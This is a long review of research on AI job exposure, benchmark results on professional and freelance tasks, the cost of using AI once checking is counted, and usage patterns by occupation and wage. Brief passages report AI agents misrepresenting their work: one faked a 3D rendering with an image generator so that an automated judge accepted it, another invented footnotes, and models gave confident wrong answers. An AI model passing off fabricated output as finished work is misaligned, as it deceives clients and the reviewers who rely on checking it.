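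Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that no data can settle the right value of δ, because δ sets how much credit to give a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet. They had seven AI models rate all 18,796 tasks again, using a description of a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs. In the version they adjusted to match recorded use of Claude, fewer workers counted as exposed than under the 2023 scores when δ was ½, but more did when only direct exposure counted. Presumably the newer system can do on its own some of what needed extra software in 2023.

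Mouchel and colleagues also tested whether giving the models better information changed the result. Each model could see recent news and research about a task, along with facts about working conditions, and had to identify the step that takes most of the time. This moved exposure towards better-paid occupations. Adjusting the scores to match Claude use moved it further, especially towards legal, financial and analytical work. Claude's users aren't typical workers, so that extra shift may reflect who had adopted Claude more than what AI can do. They therefore released the unadjusted scores as well.

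In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual exposure scores more broadly. They call them "blackbox" measures because a rater gets a list of what AI can do and returns a number without explaining where the time would be saved. In their alternative, a language model plays a worker, splits a task into steps, and estimates how long each step takes now and how much time a chatbot would save on it.

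One example is a restaurant host taking dinner reservations. Under a rubric, the estimated time saved was 80 to 100 percent. Under the step-by-step method, it was no more than 25 percent, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can't do much about a waiting list or call customers back when a table comes free. Under the rubric, 68.7 percent of 857 occupations had at least half their tasks exposed, counting any task on which AI would save at least a quarter of the time. Under the step-by-step method, 46.6 percent did.

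A weakness of Wan and colleagues' method is that the worker is also a language model, so the result is still a guess, though an explained one. The explanation is useful because someone who has worked as a restaurant host can read it and object to a particular step. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues similarly for scores that other people can inspect and reproduce. The lower figure also applies only to chatbots. Software that can open the booking system could take the reservation, so the rubric may be more accurate for restaurants that buy it.

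Physical work was the most common obstacle in the explanations. After the built-in limits of a chatbot, the main ones were privacy rules and company systems that it can't reach. An employer can often remove these two barriers by paying to connect the AI securely to its own records, which is a fixed cost in the break-even formula. A score of zero for a task behind such a barrier would therefore mean something quite different from a zero for scrubbing a floor.

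### From exposure to jobs

BLS says its categories don't measure several things, including how likely employers are to adopt AI, how many workers it might replace, and how it affects pay and productivity. Nearly every exposure score has the same limits. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) also warns that scores combining ratings with records of AI use aren't independent evidence of adoption, because they still partly reflect opinions about what AI could do.

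OpenAI's report *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) combines exposure with two other measures, demand elasticity and whether the job needs a person because of physical work, legal responsibility or a relationship such as teaching. Court reporters, for example, score 0.964 on Eloundou and colleagues' exposure measure, but in most American courts the law requires a human to certify each transcript.

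To see how elasticity affects employment, suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10 percent and the price falls by 10 percent too. If customers then buy 15 percent more, employment rises by 3.5 percent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035). If they buy only 5 percent more, it falls by 5.5 percent. OpenAI's framework sorts more than 900 occupations into four groups on this basis:

| Group | Share of US jobs | Average exposure | What puts a job there |
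|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 90% | Little need for a person, and demand unlikely to grow enough |
| Reorganising | 24% | 67% | A person is still needed, but demand is unlikely to grow enough |
| Growing with AI | 12% | 72% | Demand is likely to grow enough to offset the saved labour |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27% | Low exposure, or no clear outcome in the near term |

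Jobs in the growing group are slightly more exposed on average than jobs in the reorganising group, so exposure alone would rank the two groups in the wrong order. Richmond also found almost no correlation between exposure and elasticity of demand. According to the framework, software developers have some of the most elastic demand and home health aides some of the least. A highly exposed programmer could be in a better position than a less exposed worker whose customers won't buy more even if prices fall.

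The weak point is that a language model, GPT-5.4, estimated both the need for a person and the elasticities. For elasticity, it read a description of each occupation and estimated how much more customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 percent. Richmond considers the results largely consistent with published research, but the model's figures for teachers run from −0.3 to −0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers found −0.72. Errors of that size could move an occupation from one group to another if its elasticity is near the point where extra demand just replaces the lost work.

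Whether a job needs a person also depends partly on the definition. OpenAI's strict definition doesn't count customers' preference for talking to a human, so it puts customer service representatives at greater risk than a looser definition would. Richmond describes the groups as a map of where pressure might appear first and says they are not forecasts of job losses. So far, unemployment has risen less in the group at higher risk than in the group where OpenAI expected less change, by 0.3 percentage points compared with 0.6 between early 2024 and early 2026.

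### The missing cost

OpenAI's framework includes the price customers pay for the work, but neither it nor the other measures here include the price of AI or the wage of the worker it might replace. That leaves out half of the cost-benefit argument. As a rough illustration of what pay adds, multiply each occupation's score by its median pay in May 2024:

lawyer: 0.432 × $151,160 ≈ $65,300 a year

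secretary: 0.625 × $47,460 ≈ $29,700 a year

The secretary's job is more exposed, but the lawyer is paid more than twice as much for exposed work. A firm with one of each might therefore look at the lawyer's tasks first. The country has several times as many secretaries as lawyers, though, so a software company choosing a market would probably find more pay for exposed work among secretaries.

These amounts aren't savings, because they leave out the cost of mistakes and of checking for them. They are also calculated as if every task took equal time, with half weight for work that AI can do only with extra software. To work out the saving from either amount, an employer has to know how often AI gets the work right and how long checking it takes.

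## Can AI do paid office work, and is it cheaper?

Researchers have measured AI's ability and cost by giving it work that people are normally paid to do. The best systems now match experienced professionals at producing self-contained documents from clear instructions, and in November 2026 the best one completed 41 percent of a set of whole freelance projects. Running the AI is often cheap, but checking its work can cost a hundred times more.

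### Documents, spreadsheets and slides

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations that have large wage bills and are done mostly on a computer. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, often some files, and the expert's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a possible client, using a price list and international health standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

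For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled versions by the professional and the AI. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognisable styles, and the model Grok sometimes included its own name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71 percent of the time, so any score partly reflects the judges' taste.

In the first round, the experts rated 47.6 percent of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the top score had reached 74 percent by February 2026, with GPT-5.2 Pro. The experts preferred its work in 60 percent of cases and called a tie in 14 percent. Newer models probably do better, but a third-party version of the test can't show how they compare with people because its AI judge only ranks models against each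 other.

Wan and colleagues point out that the 44 occupations are fewer than 5 percent of those in the Labor Department's database. The tasks also leave out work that needs private data, a company's own software or conversations with other people.

### Complete freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each includes the client's brief and files and what the freelancer delivered. The projects range from an animated advertisement for a tree-care company to a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but the median price was $200.

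Three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. They agreed 94.4 percent of the time, far more often than the GDPval experts, perhaps because nearly all the early work was plainly bad. The best agent (an AI system that works through many steps on its own, using files and programs) was Manus, which had six projects accepted, or 2.5 percent. Those were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Other agents delivered corrupted files, an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and a house that changed appearance from one view to the next.

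Scores stayed below 5 percent until early 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November with the model, reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better set-ups account for part of the rise in scores since 2025. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the money ran out. An employer could use the same set-up, so the higher scores are still the relevant ones.

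### Long tasks among messy files

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the AI exactly the files it needs. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, hides them among duplicates, half-finished projects and other clients' papers. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, each of which takes an expert about two hours. One example is working out whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. An AI marks the answers against a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. The top score in February 2026 was 30 percent, from Claude Opus 4.6, but the authors had rewritten tasks to make them harder for models, so the score may understate AI's performance on ordinary work.

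In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, another test of complex work by agents. In *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Artificial Lawyer judged this score too low for unsupervised legal work but considered the model already useful when an experienced lawyer supervises it.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a less formal test, in which one of its writers gave agents three tasks from their own job. Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article to a publishing site but invented the footnotes. Only one person ran the test, spending up to an hour on each task in early 2026, and agents have since become much better at operating a computer.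 But the test took place at almost the same time as the 74 percent score on GDPval, so parity on GDPval didn't mean that AI could take over an office job.

### Why single documents and whole projects give different results

Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes the gap to GDPval's detailed instructions, since freelance clients give vague ones. In support of this, GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42 percent of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed. But Mazeika and colleagues made sure that every brief contained enough information to finish the project, so vagueness is probably not the main reason for the gap.

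The evidence is mixed on whether length is also part of the explanation. Longer work has more places to go wrong, and AI did worse on longer tasks in GDPval. On the freelance projects, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall on projects that took humans longer, and may even have risen slightly.

The kind of output probably matters most. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects mostly involve making pictures, video, sound and 3D models, because the judges had to be able to inspect the result on a screen. Agents were poor at spotting mistakes in such work. Even in 2025 they did well on the projects that needed report writing, data collection or simple sound editing. The early 2.5 percent therefore mainly measured design and media work, and is weak evidence about the work of clerks, accountants or lawyers.

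### The cost of a document, with checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also compared costs. The professional's version took 404 minutes on average and cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. A run of GPT-5 cost 474 times less, or about 76 cents. But an expert took 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess the AI's work. Suppose the expert tries AI once, checks the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. Then

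cost per task = AI run + checking + (1 − s) × cost by hand

where s is the AI's success rate. With the test's averages, this gives:

| Model | AI run | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expert alone) | none | n/a | $361 |
| GPT-4o | $0.07 | 12.5% | $402 |
| o4-mini | $0.29 | 29.1% | $342 |
| o3 | $0.75 | 35.2% | $321 |
| GPT-5 | $0.76 | 39.0% | $307 |

Using GPT-4o cost more than using any other model, even though it was the cheapest to run, because the expert nearly always had to check its work and then do the task anyway.

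Success rates have risen a great deal since. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 did these tasks for less than 1 percent of what professionals cost, according to the news site Briefly. With a 71 percent success rate and the same checking time, the cost per task falls to about $194, a little over half the cost of the expert alone. But even an AI that never failed would only cut the cost to about a quarter of the expert's if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each task.

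When the AI run costs this little, pay almost drops out of the decision. If the person checking earns the same as the person who would do the task, trying AI first saves money whenever

s > checking time ÷ time to do the task by hand

In GDPval that was 109 ÷ 404, or 27 percent. The wage appears on both sides and cancels out, so higher pay makes the saving larger but doesn't turn a loss into a saving.

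The calculation may overstate AI's relative cost because it leaves out the fact that reviewers get faster with practice and that firms also review work by people. It also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes, which could make AI look cheaper than it is.

### The cost of a whole project

Freelance projects need far more computing. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original limit as $30 per project. By July 2026 it was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which charges more. These are caps, and many runs cost less. Suppose a client uses the whole budget on every project and hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. The AI then pays for itself only on projects above a certain price, which is the budget divided by the success rate:

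| Agent | Success rate | Budget per project | Break-even project price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $363 |

Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often as Opus 4.8, but its larger budget made it a worse buy for most clients. At that budget, Fable 5.2 would save money on an average project but lose money on the median one, which cost $200. The price of human labour matters here because the run's cost is no longer trivial and the success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. It therefore makes sense for clients to give AI the expensive projects first.

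Per hour of human work, a $150 budget comes to about $5 for the average project. Allowing for a 41.3 percent success rate, it is about $13, compared with the $22 an hour that the freelancers earned on average. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, reaches a similar range by a different route:

cost of an hour of human work = λ × k × r

where r is the rent for a top-end AI chip, about $2 an hour, k is the number of chip-hours an agent needs for an hour of its work, and λ is how many agent-hours it takes to match an hour of human work. With a k of 1, λ between 0.5 and 2, and chip rents between $2 and $5, a leading model costs $1 to $10. A small model that needs a twentieth of the chip time costs 20 cents or less. Zhu uses prices from 2024 and 2025 and assumes that the AI can do the work. The estimate therefore leaves out failures and checking, which were most of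 the cost in GDPval.

### Why bills can rise while prices fall

Companies sell access to AI models by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Prices in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens, differ by a factor of a hundred:

| Model | Text the model reads | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
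| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |

An agent rereads its notes and files at every step, so it reads far more than it writes. In a hypothetical job with 200 steps, an agent might reread 100,000 tokens at each step and write 200,000 tokens in total. At Fable 5.2's full price, the reading would cost $160 and the writing $8. But developers charge much less for text the model has already processed. At Anthropic's rate of 20 cents per million tokens, the reading would cost $4. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company cut this charge by 75 percent in September, which makes long jobs much cheaper.

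The price of a given level of ability keeps falling. OpenAI halved the price of its two cheaper tiers in September, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less per token than Fable 5.1 and completes more than twice as many freelance projects. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that Opus 5 overtook Fable 5 on a third-party version of GDPval and cost less per task on a broad set of tests, $2.03 against $2.75. Opus 5 leads by more than 100 points on that version of GDPval, so the judge should prefer it in about 64 of every 100 comparisons.

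The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and on hard tasks the number of tokens can grow faster than the price falls. Agents now work for days, criticise and redo their own drafts, and give parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 coordinating more than a thousand agents. Users can also choose how hard a model thinks. On one set of tests, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens at its highest setting and 32.3 million at the next one down. At $50 per million tokens, that comes to $2,715 and $1,615.

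The best model often costs much more than one that is only slightly worse. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance. Model ML, which sells AI software to financial firms, found that GPT-6 Astra led Google's Gemini by less than a point on analytical finance and cost seven times as much. An employer with routine work can use the cheaper model and pay less each year. The leading model is worth paying for when a small improvement is worth a lot, usually in long, well-paid work or work where mistakes are costly.

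Pay also affects which abilities developers improve. The writer at Epoch AI expected AI to get better at programming faster than at writing, partly because the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers with a median salary of $133,000 and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Total wages are roughly $226 billion for the engineers and $25 billion for the writers. Programming is also easier to mark as right or wrong, so developers would probably have favoured it even if the two paid the same.

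### Right once or right every time

A success rate may not show how consistently a model solves the same task. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs (92 percent) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The task it never solved accounts for three of the five failures. The other two fell on one or two tasks, so the model solved 18 or 19 tasks (86 or 90 percent) every time.

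If its failures had been random, it would have solved only about 16 tasks on every attempt at a 92 percent success rate. Failures that cluster on the same tasks are easier for an employer to manage, because a trial can show which tasks to keep with people. If failures are random, somebody has to check everything. A firm that runs a task 5,000 times a year at 92 percent would have about 400 failures to find.

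How badly the AI fails matters as much as how often. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts take a second look at the GPT-5 work that lost to a professional's. They rated about half of it usable but weaker, 23 percent better than the professional's, and 29 percent unfit for use, including 3 percent that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, roughly 2 percent of all its work would have been catastrophic. At that rate, skipping the $86 check saves money only if a catastrophe costs less than about $4,300, even if the other bad work costs nothing.

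Models also tend to give a wrong answer instead of answering "I don't know". On a test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 did this on 50 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and Fable 5 on 55 percent. A reader can't spot such an answer by its tone, so checking takes longer.

Using AI as the checker has worked badly so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it passed far too much work, including 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, when people had accepted 6.25 percent. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had faked the picture with an image generator, and its real 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, and an AI critic improved the agents' drafts, so AI checkers can help improve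 work even though they can't yet be relied on to approve it.

Agents that operate company software can also do harm while they work, by deleting data or sharing a file too widely. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra caused such unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's hardest scenarios. Astra can also use ordinary office programs through the screen, which lowers the fixed cost of connecting AI to a firm's systems.

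### Which office work passes a cost test

Programming with automated tests is the easiest work for AI to do more cheaply than a person. Kryukov and Petrov's 63 runs cost $75 in total, or $1.19 each, and a test can catch most failures without a person. AI can also produce self-contained reports, quotes and spreadsheets for less, even with a full expert review, as long as someone has already worked out what the document should contain. Design and video projects are now cheaper with AI if the freelancer would charge more than a few hundred dollars.

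Legal and financial work that uses a firm's own files is closer to breaking even. At the 30 percent success rate of early 2026, AI would save money on a two-hour task only if checking took less than 36 minutes. At 59.3 percent, checking could take up to 71 minutes, and a supervising lawyer can often read a draft in that time. The two success rates come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is probably real.

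Using AI for short clerical tasks can take more time than it saves, even when the work is easy. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 53.9 percent. At that rate, a clerk who needs ten minutes to update a record and six to check an agent's update would lose time by using the agent. The agent could save time when the firm's software can do the checking, for example by matching an invoice to an order.

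None of these tests covers work that consists mostly of talking to clients, managing people or finding out what needs doing, so there is little evidence that AI can do this work. The tests also leave out the cost of the worst mistakes. Suppose a lawyer needs eight hours to write a research memo and one hour to check an AI's version, while a secretary needs ten minutes to write a letter and four to check one. To save time, AI has to succeed 13 percent of the time on the memo and 40 percent on the letter. By this measure the memo is the better candidate, whatever the lawyer earns, because it takes long to write and is relatively quick to check. But a false citation in the memo could lose a case, while a mistake in the letter usually requires only an apology.

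## Where is AI used at work, and does use follow pay?

Tests like GDPval show whether AI can write an acceptable quote or memo, but not whether people ask it to. Since 2025, several companies that run AI systems have matched records of user requests to occupations. These records show heavy use for well-paid office work and some of the worst-paid office work, but relatively little for managers' tasks.

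### From conversations to occupations

The Anthropic Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by task. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), software turns each conversation, and each task description in the Labor Department's database, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then assigns each conversation to the task whose numbers are closest. Each task is linked to an occupation, and each occupation to a wage. If a tenant asks Claude to explain a clause in a lease, the conversation may count as a lawyer's task at a lawyer's pay.

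The newest edition, from June 2026, samples conversations continuously instead of one week at a time, and labels what each conversation produced. About 35 percent of weekday conversations are personal, according to Anthropic (2026). Work conversations most often produce documents and reports (20 percent), explanations (9 percent) or draft emails (7 percent).

The Index also separates automation from augmentation. Asking Claude to translate a document counts as automation, and so does asking for an email and then telling Claude to make it more casual. Working through a draft with Claude, having it check something, or asking it to explain a subject counts as augmentation.

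### What AI could do and what people use it for

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined these records with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to measure observed exposure. A task counts only if it is rated feasible for AI and the records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. A job's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

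Suppose a clerk spends half the week entering data, a fifth answering letters and the rest at a front desk. If companies' software sends data entry to Claude automatically, that half counts in full. If people use Claude to help them write letters, that fifth counts for half. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 percent.

In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could speed up 94 percent of the work, but observed exposure was 33 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory also never saw Claude authorise prescription refills, a task rated fully exposed. Legal limits, special software and the need for a person to check the work could all limit use.

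The weighting also widens the gap. If programmers used Claude for every task, but only as an assistant, their score would be just 50 percent. Tasks that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot don't count. The 33 percent therefore understates how much programmers use AI.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry clerks scored 67 percent, and financial analysts were also among the most exposed. About 30 percent of workers scored zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

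Massenkoff and McCrory used American survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with workers who had zero exposure. The exposed group earned 47 percent more on average, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, against 4.5 percent of the others. This supports the idea that AI reaches well-paid work first, but the gap exists mostly because the zero-exposure group includes many kitchen and repair workers. The comparison can't show whether use rises with pay among office workers, where data entry clerks score far above most better-paid professionals.

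They also looked for effects on employment. Since late 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more among the most exposed workers than among unexposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Their method could have detected a gap of about one percentage point. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no such fall. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school. Researchers have since used payroll data to study the question in more detail.

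### Whose work is it?

Yin and Ogut use a simple ratio to measure how far Claude's users differ from the workforce:

over-representation = occupation's share of conversations ÷ its share of employment

Computer and mathematical work makes up 3.4 percent of American jobs but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, about 9 times its share of jobs. It makes up 52 percent of business use, or about 15 times its share of jobs. Food preparation makes up 8.8 percent of jobs and 0.7 percent of conversations, about 0.08 times its share of jobs. The high ratio for programmers reflects both how useful Claude is for programming and how many programmers chose Claude.

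Dividing an occupation's score by its ratio removes the second effect, at least between occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory found that occupations with higher observed exposure had weaker official projections of job growth, and Yin and Ogut found that this correction removed 45 percent of that link. Using Claude's business conversations instead of its consumer ones reversed the direction of the estimated effect on employment. The correction can't account for differences within an occupation, because nobody knows how the tasks that paralegals bring to Claude differ from the rest of their work.

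OpenAI has similar records for ChatGPT. Richmond compared each task's share of work-related ChatGPT messages in the second half of 2025 with its share of all American working time. If a task takes up 2 percent of working time and 1 percent of messages, it counts as half covered. No task can count as more than fully covered. The results for the four groups in OpenAI's framework were:

| Group | AI could affect | ChatGPT use covers | Use as a share of what is possible |
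|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Growing with AI | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Reorganising | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond reports that people use ChatGPT about three times as much in jobs at higher automation risk as in jobs facing less immediate change. The table's figures give a ratio of 3.7. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) later applied the threefold comparison to the whole workforce, which the figures don't support. Average use across all jobs is about 13.5 percent, so use in the riskiest group is about 1.8 times the average.

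Even the larger ratio adds little to the exposure ratings. The riskiest jobs contain 3.3 times as much work that AI could affect as the least affected ones, and people use ChatGPT for about a quarter of it in both groups. The jobs that OpenAI expects to grow have the highest use relative to what is possible. The measure is also purely relative, so if everyone doubled their use of ChatGPT, none of the figures would change.

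Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported the result as a finding about workers, with data entry clerks and bookkeepers using AI for three times as many of their tasks as people in less exposed jobs. But OpenAI doesn't know the occupations of the users in this data, so the data entry could have come from a shop owner or a scientist.

In later OpenAI research, *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) measured how often people use AI for tasks from other occupations. They studied more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight fields, including design, engineering, finance and law, who had stated their role when they signed up for a business account. Most messages (61.5 percent) involved generic work such as writing emails, 21.8 percent involved tasks from the sender's own occupation, and 16.8 percent involved tasks from someone else's.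 Excluding generic work, 43.5 percent of messages involved another occupation's tasks.

The share was 77 percent for customer service staff, 75 percent for designers and 56 percent for people in legal jobs. In every field other than engineering, fixing computer problems was one of the three most common engineering tasks people brought to ChatGPT. Financial calculations were also among the three most common finance tasks in every field other than finance.

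A measure that infers occupations from tasks would count the salesperson's spreadsheet as a financial analyst's use of AI. It is therefore a poor guide to who uses AI, but it may still help identify whose work is at risk. If salespeople stop sending their figures to an analyst, the analyst can lose work without using ChatGPT. Chin and Richmond can't tell whether this happens, because they don't know whether anyone used ChatGPT's answers or had a specialist check them.

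### Surveys of workers

Surveys avoid the problem by asking people both what their job is and whether they use AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Most took place in the first half of 2024, so they show early adoption rather than current use. Twelve percent of workers used generative AI at work, ranging from under 3 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In other surveys that Henseke cites, 26 percent of American workers used it at work in late 2024 and 43 percent did by early 2026.

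AI use rose steeply with exposure, from 1.5 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth of jobs to nearly 25 percent in the most exposed fifth. The exposure ratings therefore predicted real use quite well, even though language models produced them. But the link shrank by about half when Henseke controlled for education, computer use, industry and similar differences.

Henseke also found that, within the same exposed occupation, use was higher among graduates, people whose work involved more abstract problem-solving, and people with more say in how their workplace ran. Use did not clearly differ with how repetitive the work was. This is hard to explain by cost alone, because repetitive work should be the easiest to automate. It makes more sense if most early users wanted an assistant and chose for themselves when to use it.

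Workers who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than others to report that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to report new tasks. Their jobs may already have been changing. Henseke tried to account for this by comparing similar occupations in countries with high and low adoption, and found no clear effect.

### Does use rise with pay?

People tend to use Claude for tasks from jobs that pay more than average. In February 2026, the tasks in conversations on Claude's website and app were usually done by workers earning an average of $47.90 an hour, according to the March edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026). The average American wage reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, was $37.30. The Claude figure had fallen from $49.30 in January 2025, partly because new users asked more simple questions about topics such as sports results, and partly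 because programming moved to other Anthropic products. These averages include personal conversations, so they are a rough guide to paid work.

Near the top of the pay scale, the link between AI use and pay depends on whether one counts users' jobs or their tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying its users and linked about 9,700 responses to their records. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents, about three times their 7 percent share of American jobs, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude often, but for work other than managing, such as writing or analysis. Measured by task, use probably peaks below the top of the pay scale, among programmers and analysts. The survey left out people who rarely use Claude, so it can't show how many managers use it.

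Pay is more clearly related to how much computing people use. In the June edition, a typical work conversation in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as one in the worst-paid third. Conversations about the tasks of marketing managers, who earn about $80 an hour, used 2.5 times as many tokens as those about the tasks of editors, who earn $37. There are large exceptions, such as pharmacists, who earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. About 44 percent of the link between pay and token use arises because well-paid occupations produce more things that take a lot of computing, such as apps.

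People also choose more expensive models for better-paid work. In February, among paying users of Claude's website and app, the share of conversations using Opus, then Anthropic's most capable and expensive class of model, was 1.5 percentage points higher for every extra $10 an hour that a task's usual workers earned. Among businesses connecting their own software to Claude, it was 2.8 points higher. Between tasks whose workers earn $30 an hour and those whose workers earn $80, the difference is 7.5 points for the first group and 14 for the second.

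This is what the cost argument predicts, because a better answer is worth more when the work is worth more, and businesses that pay for every token have the most reason to weigh that value against the price. But programming is both well paid and what Opus is best known for, so some of the link may come from what the model is good at. The link also concerns how much people spend on AI once they have decided to use it, not which work they automate first.

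### Which work do people hand over?

In ordinary conversations, users stay more involved in better-paid work. Users in the best-paid third had 1.53 times as many exchanges as users in the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much each time. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that AI helps these workers more than it replaces them. The pattern also fits the break-even formula, in which expensive mistakes and long checks make automation less attractive.

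Automated use is most common where companies connect their software directly to Claude, and it covers both low-paid and high-paid work. Programming is the largest category. Customer service, such as answering questions about payments and bills, also accounts for much of this use, which is why customer service jobs rank so high for observed exposure. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of this traffic used for sales research and cold emails at least doubled, as did the share used for monitoring financial markets and proposing investments.

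How much of a task people automate also depends partly on the software around the model. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in Claude's chat and office products, but one instruction in Claude Code, a programming tool that works through long jobs on its own. About two thirds of the difference in delegation between the products came from people handing over more of the same kinds of work. The difference remained when the products used the same model. A firm can buy this software for low-paid or high-paid work.

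The need to check AI's work still limits what firms can hand over to it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything the agents produced, so employees have started building tools to monitor them. Anthropic sells the agents and uses them far more than most firms do, so its experience is at best an early sign of what others will face.

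### What firms stop paying for

In the Atlanta Fed's (2026) survey of executives, 78 percent of the American firms used AI, and the executives reported little effect on employment or productivity so far. They expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25 percent and cut headcount by 1.2 percent over the next three years.

Spending on freelancers shows a much bigger change. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, which sells business cards and expense-management software. Stevens works for Ramp, which has a commercial interest in drawing attention to its data and to ways of cutting costs. The study covers firms that paid for freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share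 going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent.

Stevens estimated how much AI replaced freelancers by comparing firms that had relied heavily on freelance marketplaces with firms that had used them little. The heaviest users, which had put at least three quarters of their spending into the marketplaces, added about 3 cents of AI spending for every dollar they cut from their marketplace spending. The next group added 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two. Neither figure includes the cost of engineers or the time employees spend using AI.

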